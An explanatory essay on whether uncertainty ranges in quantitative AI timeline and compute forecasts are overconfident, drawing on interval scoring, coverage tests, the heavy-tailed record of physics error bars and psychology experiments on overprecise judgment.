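# How overconfident are the uncertainty ranges in quantitative AI forecasts

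## What an uncertainty range claims and how it can be checked

Quantitative AI forecasts are numerical estimates of how AI will develop, most commonly of when it will reach a defined ability and how much computation developers will need to train such a system. Forecasters rarely know either quantity well, so they usually publish an uncertainty range with their central estimate. The range gives a low and a high value, with a stated probability, often 80% or 90%, that the true value lies between them. In physics, laboratory studies of judgment and energy forecasting, such ranges have contained the true value less often than stated. It is harder to tell whether AI forecasts are also overconfident, because most of the dates they concern have not arrived.

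### Two examples

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival before June 2027 (the 10th percentile), a 50% chance before January 2030 (the median), and a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070 (the 90th percentile) or never. The two outer dates form an 80% range. The forecast assumes that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a late arrival would not count against it if governments slowed the field down.

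The median of Lifland's range is less than three years after the lower end but four decades before the upper end. In a distribution with such a long late tail, the single most likely year usually comes before the median, and readers often confuse the two. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI surpasses humans in 2027. They later added a note to explain that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

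The second example is Cotra's (2020) estimate, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, of how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution, using the algorithms of 2020. Cotra took six reference points, most of them from biology, and gave each a probability. The lowest is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, with a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest is the computation all nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, with a median of about 10⁴¹. These medians come from the summary in Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*. Cotra put a total of 35% on the three lowest reference points, 30% on the next, which has a median near 3×10³⁴, 25% on the two highest, and 10% on the possibility that all six are too low.

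Those weights put the 50th percentile near 3×10³⁴, the 10th somewhere between 10²⁸ and 10³², and the 90th at 10⁴¹ or a little above. Cotra did not estimate how much computation the last 10% would involve, because the method could not provide a number. The forecast therefore gives an upper end for an 80% range but not for a 90% range, which needs a 95th percentile.

### Why computation needs a logarithmic scale

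A range from 10³⁰ to 10⁴¹ is better measured on a logarithmic scale, which gives each order of magnitude, or factor of ten, the same length. The range then runs from 30 to 41 and is 11 orders of magnitude wide. On an ordinary axis, the values between 10⁴⁰ and 10⁴¹ would take up nine tenths of the length, and the midpoint would be 5×10⁴⁰, far above Cotra's median.

A more fundamental reason is that compute requirements are products. For most of the reference points, Cotra multiplied the computation a model performs per second of experience, the length of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model helped, and the number of such stretches in training. On a logarithmic scale the factors add, so a tenfold error in any of them shifts the total by one unit. In Cotra's estimate, the length of experience could be anywhere from one second to a billion seconds, which alone puts nine orders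 of magnitude of uncertainty into the total.

Progress in algorithms works the same way. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has published work on AI forecasting, defines effective compute as software quality multiplied by physical computation. If one FLOP with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, effective compute has grown by one order of magnitude without new hardware.

### Coverage, and why it is not enough

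A single outcome can almost never prove a range wrong. If the Automated Coder arrives in early 2027, it will fall outside Lifland's August range, but even well-constructed 80% ranges should miss one time in five. The stated probability can be tested only over many ranges. Coverage is the share of those ranges that contain the true value, and a forecaster is calibrated if coverage matches the stated probability in the long run.

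However, a forecaster can achieve the right coverage without giving useful information. A range from zero to infinity always contains the answer, so a forecaster who gives that range nine times, and then one so narrow that it will almost certainly miss, will look perfectly calibrated at 90%. Width alone is no better a guide, because a wide range may reflect real ignorance or just caution, and a narrow one may reflect knowledge or bluffing.

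Statisticians deal with this by scoring width and misses together. One common rule is the interval score, in which lower is better. For a range from *l* to *u* with stated probability 1 − α, and a true value *y*, the score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (the distance by which *y* falls outside the range).

The second term is zero when the range contains *y*. For an 80% range α is 0.2, so each unit of distance outside the range costs ten units of width. For a 90% range it costs twenty. Here are three 80% ranges for a compute requirement, with width and distance both in orders of magnitude:

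| Range | Score if the truth is 10³³ | Score if the truth is 10³¹ |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² to 10³⁴ | 2 | 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 |
| 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ | 6 | 6 |
| 10²⁰ to 10⁴⁵ | 25 | 25 |

The narrowest range scores best if it contains the outcome, but scores worse than the middle range if it misses by a single order of magnitude. The widest range scores worst in both columns, even though it never misses.

The factor 2/α gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call such a scoring rule "proper" in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. Suppose a forecaster considers raising the top of an 80% range by a small amount *d*. The extra width always adds *d* to the penalty, but the penalty for a miss falls by 10*d* whenever the true value lies above the range. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as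 the chance of a value above it exceeds 10%, so the forecaster should stop at the 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the bottom at the 10th. The blog post *A Proper Scoring Rule for Confidence Intervals* recommends measuring width and distance on a logarithmic scale, so that the lower end still matters. In plain FLOP, the width of a range from 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ would hardly change if its lower end moved to 10²⁰.

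Coverage and the interval score can rank two forecasters differently. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2020) compares one-week-ahead influenza forecasts from two statistical models in the 2016–2017 season. The first model's 80% ranges contained 88% of the observations, while the second's contained all of them, which is further from the stated 80%. Yet the second model scored better, at 0.25 against 0.35 (lower is better), on a version of the interval score that pools eleven ranges of different probability with the median. The two models' ranges were about equally wide on average, but the first model incurred larger penalties for misses.

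### How much ten ranges can prove

Suppose a forecaster gives ten 90% ranges and three of them miss. If the forecaster is calibrated and the questions are independent, the number of misses follows the binomial distribution. The chance of exactly *k* misses is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of ten, times 0.1<sup>*k*</sup> × 0.9<sup>10 − *k*</sup>. That gives 34.9% for no misses, 38.7% for one and 19.4% for two, or 93% together, so the chance of three or more misses is 7%.

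With ten 90% ranges, three misses are suspicious but not enough to reject calibration at the usual 5% level. Four are enough, because a calibrated forecaster would miss four or more only 1.3% of the time. With ten 80% ranges, a calibrated forecaster would miss three or more 32% of the time, so three misses would be very weak evidence of overconfidence.

The test also often fails to detect moderate overconfidence. If the forecaster's 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time, ten questions will produce four or more misses in 83% of cases, so the test will usually expose the problem. If the ranges contain the truth 70% of the time, misses are still three times as frequent as they should be, but ten questions will produce four or more in only 35% of cases.

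All of this assumes that a miss on one question doesn't make a miss on the next more likely. That is seldom true of AI questions, because benchmark scores, revenue and milestone dates all depend on how fast AI is progressing. Suppose a forecaster gives 90% ranges for ten questions about next year. There is a 20% chance that the overall pace of progress surprises everyone, in which case each range has a 40% chance of missing. Otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Every range is still a correct 90% range, since 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. But the chance of three or more misses rises from 7% to 17%, and the chance of four or more from 1.3% to 12%. A calibrated forecaster would therefore have four or more misses about one year in eight, though that result would look like proof of overconfidence if misses were assumed to be independent.

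A standard formula turns this into an effective number of questions: *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between misses, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always occur together. In the example ρ is 0.25, so the ten questions carry about as much information on coverage as three independent ones. Asking more questions of the same kind adds little, since even a hundred would count as fewer than four.

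A surprise of this kind seems to have occurred in the autumn of 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's own contribution to research had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the probability of a speed-up that large below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their models. All of them then concluded that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Previously, the most bullish of them had given even odds of its arrival before 2029. One estimate about one company had moved several people's forecasts in the same direction at once, although the estimate is itself uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by anything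 from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

When forecast questions are related, it is also unclear how to combine their results into an overall score. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75% with more data. The 65% figure came from grouping similar predictions into categories. Counting each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84% from the same data.

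### Narrow ranges and misplaced ones

Low coverage can come from either of two faults, and the sides on which the misses fall help to tell them apart. Take two forecasters who have each given ten 80% ranges, six of which held:

- Forecaster A: two true values above the range, two below.
- Forecaster B: four true values above the range, none below.

Forecaster A shows overprecision. The central estimates are about right on average, but the ranges are too narrow for their accuracy. Forecaster B shows directional bias, because the estimates are too low. Widening the ranges by an inflation factor is the natural remedy for A. It would also improve B's coverage, but B would still underestimate, and readers would get wider ranges when shifting the estimates upward could remove the error. Four misses are weak evidence for either diagnosis. Even without any bias, four independent misses would all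 fall on the same side one time in eight, and more often if the questions share a cause.

The pattern is easier to see with more outcomes. Bracher and colleagues describe a chart that shows the percentile of each forecast where the true value fell. The chart is roughly flat for a calibrated forecaster. True values pile up at both ends if the ranges are too narrow, in the middle if they are too wide, and at one end if the estimates are biased.

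In psychology, Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* similarly distinguishes overprecision, in which a person's probability distribution is too narrow, from overestimation, in which people think they performed better than they did. Moore and Healy point out that the most popular experimental method, asking people how sure they are of each answer, cannot distinguish the two. Asking for ranges for numerical quantities can isolate overprecision, and in such experiments 90% ranges have contained the true value less than half the time.

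### Three kinds of spread

Discussions of AI forecasts often use "the range" for three different things. The August forecasts for the Automated Coder show how far apart the first two can be:

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
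| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Each row gives one forecaster's range, and only these individual ranges have a stated probability that coverage can test. The medians in the middle column run from November 2027 to January 2030, a spread of 26 months, while Lifland's 80% range spans more than 43 years. The spread of medians measures disagreement between forecasters. A headline that experts expect the Automated Coder "between 2027 and 2030" would present that spread as a confident forecast, which neither Halstead nor Lifland made. Forecasters who read the same evidence and talk to one another can agree closely on a median while each remains very unsure of it.

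The third kind of range comes from a model. Forecasters run the model on many combinations of inputs, drawn from distributions they consider plausible, and collect the resulting dates. The range reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about the model itself, unless someone adds that by hand, and uncertainty about the model can be large. When the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its model in late 2025, the new one put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). For this reason, the group also publishes "all-things-considered" forecasts, in which each author adjusts the model's output by judgment. The table gives forecasts of this type.

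Cotra's work contains both kinds of doubt. It allows for error in the framework by setting aside a 10% probability that all six reference points fail. This allowance also affects the forecast dates, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case. According to Epoch AI's summary, the resulting distribution had a 10th percentile of 2031, a median of 2052 and a 90th percentile after 2100. Cotra did not treat this output as a final view, and argued that the model gave too much probability to early dates, because it ignored bottlenecks such as regulation, and too little to arrival by later dates, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then.

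## The record of error bars in physical measurement

Physicists have attached error bars to their results for more than a century, and later measurements show how accurate those error bars were. A physicist who reports a value of 100 ± 2 normally means that the error has a standard deviation of 2. If errors follow a normal distribution, 98 to 102 is a 68% range and 96 to 104 is a 95% range.

### Old constants and later values

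*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 1986) compared older values of quantities such as the speed of light and the mass of the electron with later ones. It introduced the surprise index, the share of new results more than 2.3 of the old standard deviations from the old result. About 98% of a normal distribution lies within that distance, so the index should be about 2%. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) gives the observed figure as roughly 10 to 40%, which means that ranges that should have contained about 98% of later results contained roughly 60 to 90%.

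The 2% benchmark assumes that the new value is almost exact. If the new value were only as precise as the old one, its own error would raise the index to 10% even with perfect error bars. The lowest observed figures are therefore weak evidence of overprecision unless the later measurements were much more precise, as they often were. Error in the new value is far too small an effect to explain an index of 40%.

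Some individual misses were large. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge turned out 15 years later to be off by three standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Henrion and Fischhoff also describe six measurements of a particle physics parameter, all made before 1973, that agreed reasonably well with one another. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has found the experimental cause.

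Recommended values have a similar history, although the experts who compile them try to allow for every source of error. Grégis (2018), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, plots the recommended values of Planck's constant since 1941. The values converge over time, but several times, such as between 1950 and 1952, they jumped so far that the old and new error bars did not overlap.

### The speed of light

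Measurements of the speed of light show how this can happen even when several experiments agree. *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022) gives most of the values below, and the first comes from Bokulich and Bocchi's *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*. The last column compares each value with today's, 299,792.458 km/s.

| Year | Source of the value | Speed (km/s) | Miss, in stated standard deviations |
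|---|---|---|---|
| 1927 | Michelson | 299,796 ± 4 | 0.9 too high |
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 too low |
| 1937 | Anderson | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 too low |
| 1940 | Hüttel | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 too low |
| 1941 | Anderson | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 too low |
| 1942 | Birge (recommended value) | 299,776 ± 4 | 4.1 too low |
| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 too high |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8 too high |
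| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0 too high |

Three of the four measurements from 1935 to 1941 missed by about two standard deviations or less, which would not be alarming for any one of them, but all four were too low. Their average, with the usual weights favouring the more precise results, is 299,773 ± 4.6, which misses by more than four standard deviations. Averaging reduces independent errors but not a shared error, and the stated uncertainty shrinks in either case. Raymond Birge, the physicist who compiled the recommended constants of the period, considered these and other results and settled on an uncertainty of ± 4. Under a normal distribution, a miss as large as Birge's has a probability of about 1 in 25,000.

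The range was too narrow partly because of how Birge treated the most influential experiment. The 1935 team had taken almost 3,000 readings, most tightly clustered but some widely scattered. Birge classed the scattered readings as bad and based the ± 6 on the rest. The standard deviation of all the readings was 13.3, which would have put today's value less than one and a half standard deviations away.

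Radar work outside the laboratory helped correct the official speed of light. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by radar noticed that the official value produced consistent errors in distance, and that a higher value removed most of them. Carl Aslakson found a similar discrepancy while surveying with an American radar system. *Cognitive Challenges in Estimating Uncertainty* (2008), a draft chapter from the US Climate Change Science Program, notes that the recommended error bars in Henrion and Fischhoff's chart excluded today's value for about 25 years.

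### Forty-one thousand measurements

A much larger study makes it unlikely that Henrion and Fischhoff's findings are peculiar to famous constants or to the ones they picked. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2017) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from medicine, particle physics, nuclear physics and interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories measure the same thing without knowing one another's results. Bailey included only quantities with at least five independent measurements with clearly stated uncertainties, and kept results that their authors later withdrew or corrected, since they were the best available when they appeared.

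The true values are unknown, so Bailey compared the measurements with one another. For two measurements *x*₁ ± *u*₁ and *x*₂ ± *u*₂ of the same quantity, the normalized difference is

*z* = |*x*₁ − *x*₂| / √(*u*₁² + *u*₂²).

The denominator is the standard deviation that the difference should have if the two errors are independent. For example, results of 100 ± 3 and 110 ± 4 differ by 10 and have a combined uncertainty of 5, so *z* is 2. Bailey computed *z* for every pair and weighted the pairs so that a quantity with ten measurements, and therefore 45 pairs, counted ten times instead of 45. The table gives the share of pairs with *z* above various values, and its last column gives the *z* that 95% of pairs stayed within.

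| Data | *z* > 1 | *z* > 2 | *z* > 3 | *z* > 5 | 95% of pairs within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% | 3.5 |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 3.7 |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.0 |
| Physical constants | 42% | 22% | 14% | 7.8% | 7.2 |
| Interlaboratory comparisons | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% | 9.0 |
| Normal distribution | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% | 1.96 |

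Most fields come fairly close to a normal distribution near the middle. In nuclear physics, 32% of pairs of measurements should differ by more than one combined uncertainty if errors are normal, and 38% do. Only about one pair in 1.7 million should differ by more than five combined uncertainties, but one in 30 does.

A Student-t distribution fits these data far better than a normal one. Its density is proportional to

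[1 + (*z*/σ)²/ν]^−(ν + 1)/2.

The parameter σ sets the width of the core, and ν, the number of degrees of freedom, sets the weight of the tails. When ν is very large, the distribution is normal. When ν is 1, it is a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no standard deviation. Far from the centre, the chance of exceeding *z* falls in proportion to *z*^−ν. With ν = 2, a difference twice as large is therefore only four times as rare. Under a normal distribution, a difference of ten standard deviations is about 10¹⁶ times as rare as a difference of five.

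Bailey's fitted values of ν were 3.3 for medicine, 2.8 for particle physics, 2.0 for nuclear physics, 1.8 for the constants and 1.6 for the interlaboratory comparisons. The values of σ were mostly close to 1, as expected for accurate error bars. The main exception was the interlaboratory comparisons, where σ was 1.6, so the error bars were too small even for ordinary disagreements. In the nuclear fit, half of all pairs disagree by less than 0.73, against 0.67 for a normal distribution. A typical error bar in nuclear physics is therefore about the right size for a typical error, and the main problem is the rare large errors.

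Smaller studies had found heavy tails before Bailey's. *On the probability distribution of the experimental results* (Bukhvostov, 1997) found that the frequency of errors in particle physics falls with their size much more slowly than under a normal distribution, and more slowly still beyond three standard deviations. Several of the earlier studies reported lighter tails than Bailey's, but they had excluded some measurements. The largest discarded the fifth of its data that disagreed most. *Comparison of recent estimators of uncertainty on the mean* (Pernot and Berthet, 2022) cites Bailey in arguing that nothing justifies assuming normally distributed errors in scientific measurement.

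### How much wider the error bars would have to be

Multiplying every error bar by the same factor divides every *z* by that factor. For constants, 95% of pairs agree within 7.2 combined uncertainties, so error bars would have to be 7.2/1.96 ≈ 3.7 times as wide for 95% of pairs to fall within the usual limit of 1.96. The factor is 1.9 for particle physics and 1.8 for medicine.

The required factor is much smaller for ranges with a lower stated probability. Interpolating between Bailey's disagreement rates gives these approximate values:

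| Stated probability | Physical constants | Particle physics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 3.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

When errors have heavy tails, no single inflation factor can correct the ranges at every confidence level. A factor large enough to correct the 95% ranges of physical constants would make the 68% ranges far too wide. This matters for AI forecasts because most of them come with 80% ranges.

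The column for constants also depends heavily on one quantity. It covers only seven constants and 320 measurements, and 89 of those are of Newton's gravitational constant, *G*, which is notoriously hard to measure. Without *G*, ν rises from 1.8 to 3.2, close to the figure for medicine. *Space-Based Lock-In Determination of Newton's Gravitational Constant* (2026) reports that the disagreement over *G* is still unresolved, and that the official compilation of constants now multiplies the uncertainties of its data on the fine-structure constant by 2.5. According to *CODATA Recommended Values of the Fundamental Physical Constants* (2024), the uncertainties of several constants rose slightly in the 2022 revision, mainly because the uncertainty of the fine-structure constant had risen.

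### Where error bars hold up better

Two groups of measurements in Bailey's data came much closer to a normal distribution. In the first, six leading national laboratories measured physical standards, such as mass and length, and ν was about 10. These laboratories share methods and compare results regularly. Their skill alone does not explain the result, because the same six had a ν of only 2.1 when they measured chemical quantities, such as the mercury in salmon.

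The other group, measurements of stable particles made since 2000, had a ν of 7.6. More than a third of them came from two very similar experiments, so shared methods could explain part of the agreement. But the remaining measurements had a ν of 5.3, which is not significantly different. Even at ν = 10, disagreements of more than five standard deviations are about a thousand times as frequent as under a normal distribution.

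Newer evidence from the Large Hadron Collider is more favourable. When a search for a new particle finds nothing, physicists publish an upper limit on how often the collider could be producing it. They also publish the limit they would expect if the particle did not exist, with bands that readers take as 68% and 95% ranges for the observed limit. Sahin and Özcan (2026), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of LHC Exotic Physics Results*, checked nearly 400 plots of these limits from 55 publications by the collider's two largest collaborations, CMS and ATLAS. The CMS bands contained 66.1% and 95.3% of the observed points, very close to 68% and 95%. The ATLAS bands contained 73.3% and 99.2%, so the wider band was, if anything, too wide.

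This is an easier test than Bailey's. The bands describe how the data should fluctuate if a very well-tested theory is correct, and nobody compares them with the true value of an unknown quantity. Some teams also compute the expected limit after fitting their model to the data, which can bring it closer to the observed limit. The result is still good evidence that physicists can quantify random variation accurately when they understand its source.

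### Why the large misses happen

More data reduces random error but not systematic error. If a ruler is 1% too short, a thousand readings will give a very precise length that is 1% too long. Experimenters look for such effects, correct for those they find and add an allowance for what remains uncertain, but the allowance covers only what they have thought of. Statisticians call the missing part "dark uncertainty". *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019) explains that it shows up only when results scatter more than their error bars allow.

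Even when physicists carefully account for the known sources of error, their error bars can omit one that nobody has thought of. For the first five years of the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) near Geneva, nobody considered that local trains might affect its measurements of the mass of the Z boson. Better monitoring then revealed unexpected variations in the accelerator's magnetic field. After a long investigation, physicists traced them to current that leaked from electric railway lines and flowed through the collider's vacuum pipe.

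Other misses had more ordinary causes. A German team's 1996 value for *G* differed from the accepted one by 50 standard deviations, and finding the cause, a false assumption about one component, took eight years. At the US standards institute, a ring that held samples in place slipped slowly over 35 years and distorted several measurements of radioactive half-lives. In a comparison of radioactivity in water, one laboratory reported 139,352 ± 0.82 units when the true value was about 31.

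None of this explains why the errors have heavy tails. If all scientists understated their uncertainty by the same factor, *z* would follow a wider normal distribution, and very large misses would still be extremely rare. Selective publication does not explain the tails either. If errors were normal, journals would have to reject millions of studies for each false five-standard-deviation result they printed.

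Bailey's explanation starts from the checks that researchers make before they publish:

1. An experiment contains a systematic effect that the team doesn't know about.
2. The team repeats the measurement under different conditions. If the results scatter more than the error bar allows, the team looks for the cause and either removes it or widens the error bar.
3. Large effects are more likely to cause visible scatter, so most of the effects that survive are small.
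4. Occasionally a large effect also survives, because the team never varied the condition that mattered or because the check missed it by chance.

If large effects become rarer according to a power law with exponent α, the errors that survive checking approximately follow a Student-t distribution with ν = *N* − 1 + α, where *N* is the number of truly independent checks. With α = 1, the observed ν of 2 or 3 corresponds to only two or three checks, which is plausible because repeat measurements usually share people, equipment and theory. The power law is an assumption, however, and Bailey supports it with the similar pattern of failures in software, power grids and other complex systems rather than direct evidence on experimental errors.

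*Statistical Models with Uncertain Error Parameters* (2018) shows that the same distribution also arises when scientists know the size of a systematic error only approximately. If the relative uncertainty in the error's standard deviation is *r*, the result is equivalent to a Student-t distribution with ν = 1/(2*r*²). An *r* of 50% gives ν = 2, and 35% gives about 4, which covers most of the range Bailey observed. According to the same paper, systematic errors are often uncertain by several tens of percent. Error bars that are right on average could therefore produce tails this heavy if scientists cannot tell which ones are too small.

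### Agreement among results published close together

Physicists also influence one another's results, which historians of physics call the bandwagon effect. Bailey found that pairs of physics results agreed better when they were published a few years apart, which was not true in medicine. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* (2005) describes particle properties whose measured values clustered around one figure for years and then moved suddenly to another, often many error bars away.

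In 1957, Birge reviewed earlier measurements of the speed of light. Six investigators had used four different methods to obtain eight values, which agreed about twice as well as their stated errors implied. Yet all were wrong by a similar amount in the same direction. Birge suspected that the cause was how experimenters look for faults. A new apparatus usually gives results far from the accepted value at first, so the experimenter looks for errors until the result is close to that value, and then stops.

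Close agreement between measurements from the same period can therefore be a poor guide to accuracy. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) treats false results that other teams replicate as more worrying than those that fail to replicate. Bailey's figures probably understate the problem, because the bandwagon effect can lead several measurements to agree with one another and all be wrong.

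Physicists have a partial remedy, blind analysis, which hides the result from the people analysing the data so that they cannot keep making corrections until it looks right. In a measurement of the muon's magnetism at Fermilab, a US particle physics laboratory, an outsider shifted the rate of the clock that timed the data by a small secret amount. Six groups then analysed the data separately, each with its own additional hidden shift. The collaboration removed the last shift only after it had compared the results and decided to publish.

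### How far the comparison with AI forecasts goes

Physicists can repeat a measurement, change the apparatus and wait for a rival laboratory to use a different method, but an AI forecaster who gives a date for the first Automated Coder will see at most one outcome, possibly years later. Forecasters also rely on much of the same evidence, such as METR's measurements, and read one another's estimates before publishing their own. Under Bailey's model, so few independent checks should produce very heavy tails.

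Forecasts in other fields have also been overconfident. In 1994 Shlyakhter and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed model to past errors. The fitted values, as reported by Hammitt and Shlyakhter, imply that about a quarter of physical measurements miss by more than two stated standard deviations, compared with almost half of projections of population and energy use.

There are also reasons to expect AI ranges to do better. Physicists seldom repeat a measurement unless they expect to improve on the last one. In Bailey's data, the typical new measurement of a constant had an uncertainty 1.8 times smaller than the best earlier one. This gives physicists a motive to report narrow error bars, and an overlooked effect matters more easily when the error bar is small. Among measurements of nuclear lifetimes, those with stated uncertainties below 0.5% had a σ of 1.9, against 1.0 for the less precise ones.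 An AI forecaster who gives a range of four decades is not competing to be precise. But claiming less precision does not guarantee good coverage. When Bailey compared whole fields, those with larger relative uncertainties tended to have heavier tails.

Measurement error bars and AI forecast ranges are also meant to include different things. Isaac explains that, under international guidelines for measurement, scientists should justify each part of the stated uncertainty and not make arbitrary additions for unknown effects. An ordinary error bar is therefore designed to leave out surprises like the LEP trains. But Cotra's 10% allowance for the failure of all six reference points is just such an arbitrary addition, and the AI Futures Project's all-things-considered forecasts also go beyond the output of a model. Forecasts of this kind may already cover some of the gap that Bailey measured. Assuming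 that they cover all of it would be risky, since Birge's recommended values were also meant to account for every source of error.

Very wide ranges also leave less room for extreme misses. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% range for a compute requirement of 10³⁰ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. If the distribution is normal on a logarithmic scale, its standard deviation is 4.3 orders of magnitude, and a value five standard deviations below the median would be near 10¹⁴ FLOP. A single modern AI chip performs that much computation in a fraction of a second, so the true requirement cannot be that low. The heaviest tails in Bailey's data therefore cannot fully apply to such a range. They are more relevant to a narrow forecast, such as Daniel Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder, which spans just over three years.

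For 80% ranges, the physics record gives inflation factors of about 1.4 to 1.7. These would be too small if AI forecasters are less well calibrated than physicists, and too large if they have already allowed generously for the unknown. The factors also come from error bars that physicists calculated partly from repeated instrument readings, whereas AI forecasters have to estimate nearly all of their uncertainty by judgment.

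## Experiments on ranges given by people

Psychologists have studied ranges based on judgment since the 1960s. In the standard experiment, participants choose a low and a high value for a quantity, such as the height of Mount Everest, so that they are 90% sure the true value lies in between. The researchers already know the answers, so they can measure how often the ranges contain them over dozens of questions in one session.

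### Coverage in the standard experiment

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa reported the best-known early result in 1969. They asked students for 98% ranges, which should miss the true value 2% of the time. The ranges missed it 42% of the time, according to *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997). Alpert and Raiffa urged their students to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!", meaning to move the outer bounds of their ranges further apart, but such warnings have had only modest effects.

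Yaniv and Foster put 42 general-knowledge questions to three groups of about 44 people. The first group gave 95% ranges, which contained the truth 43% of the time. The second gave a best guess with a plus-or-minus error, and those ranges contained the truth 45% of the time. The third answered as if a friend had asked them in conversation, by picking a scale, such as decades or centuries, and marking one interval on it. These intervals contained the truth 55% of the time, or 46% without the coarsest scale, which always contained the answer. The 95% ranges were not significantly wider than the conversational ones.

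The errors also had heavy tails. In the 95% group, one answer in 18 was more than ten range-widths from the midpoint of the range. Normally distributed errors with the same coverage would practically never be that large.

Some of this overprecision could come from inconsistency. If a person's ranges have the right width on average but vary at random, the narrow ones lose more coverage than the wide ones gain. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that inconsistency explained only part of the problem. The main cause was that people's ranges were systematically too narrow for their accuracy, sometimes only 40% as wide as necessary.

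Soll and Klayman also showed that the wording of the question matters. When people gave an 80% range as a single answer, it contained the truth 39% of the time. If errors were normally distributed, ranges 40% as wide as necessary would have this coverage. Other people gave the two ends separately, as a number they were 90% sure was too low and a number they were 90% sure was too high. These two answers also define an 80% range, but it contained the truth 57% of the time. The philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern cite this difference in an objection to the whole line of research.

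### Whether experts do better

Students guessing at trivia may be a poor guide to specialists who forecast in their own field. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) compared experts with novices by giving the same 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half of the questions concerned the university and half the technology industry, so each group was expert on one half and novice on the other. The researchers asked for 90% ranges and told everyone to expect about four correct answers to fall outside their ranges.

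On questions with a percentage as the answer, experts' ranges contained the truth 44% of the time and novices' ranges 41%, a difference too small to be reliable. The experts did know more, and the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the truth, but their ranges were also narrower, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. For example, if an expert's errors are half as large as a novice's and the expert's ranges are half as wide, both will contain the truth equally often.

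The expert's ranges are still more useful, because halving both the widths and the errors halves the interval score, where lower is better. But knowing more about a subject does not make a person's 90% ranges more likely to contain the true value.

On questions about quantities, experts had somewhat better coverage, 43% against 36% for non-experts. Most of the gap came from students answering questions about the technology industry. Their errors were large, and their ranges were too narrow by more than usual. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that the size of the numbers caused this, since the true values averaged over 27 billion for the industry and only about 12,000 for the university. Compute requirements are far larger than either, though forecasters who work in orders of magnitude partly avoid this problem.

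McKenzie and colleagues also review earlier studies of professionals. The table sets these beside the experiments above.

| People and questions | Stated probability | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Soll and Klayman's participants, whole ranges | 80% | 39% |
| Students and technology professionals, both subjects | 90% | about 40% |
| Currency experts and well-informed novices, exchange rates a day or a week ahead | 90% | 40–56% |
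| Professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management, own field | 90% or 95% | typically 40–60% |
| Yaniv and Foster's participants, general knowledge | 95% | 43% |
| Alpert and Raiffa's students | 98% | 58% |
| Auditors, account balances | 98% | 93% |

The auditors are the exception, with 98% ranges that were only slightly too narrow and 50% and 80% ranges that were, if anything, too wide. They were estimating the kind of figure they work with, but they also had detailed training in probability distributions and several chances to revise their answers, so their expertise may not explain the result. AI forecasters who spend months on a model take similar care but get far less feedback.

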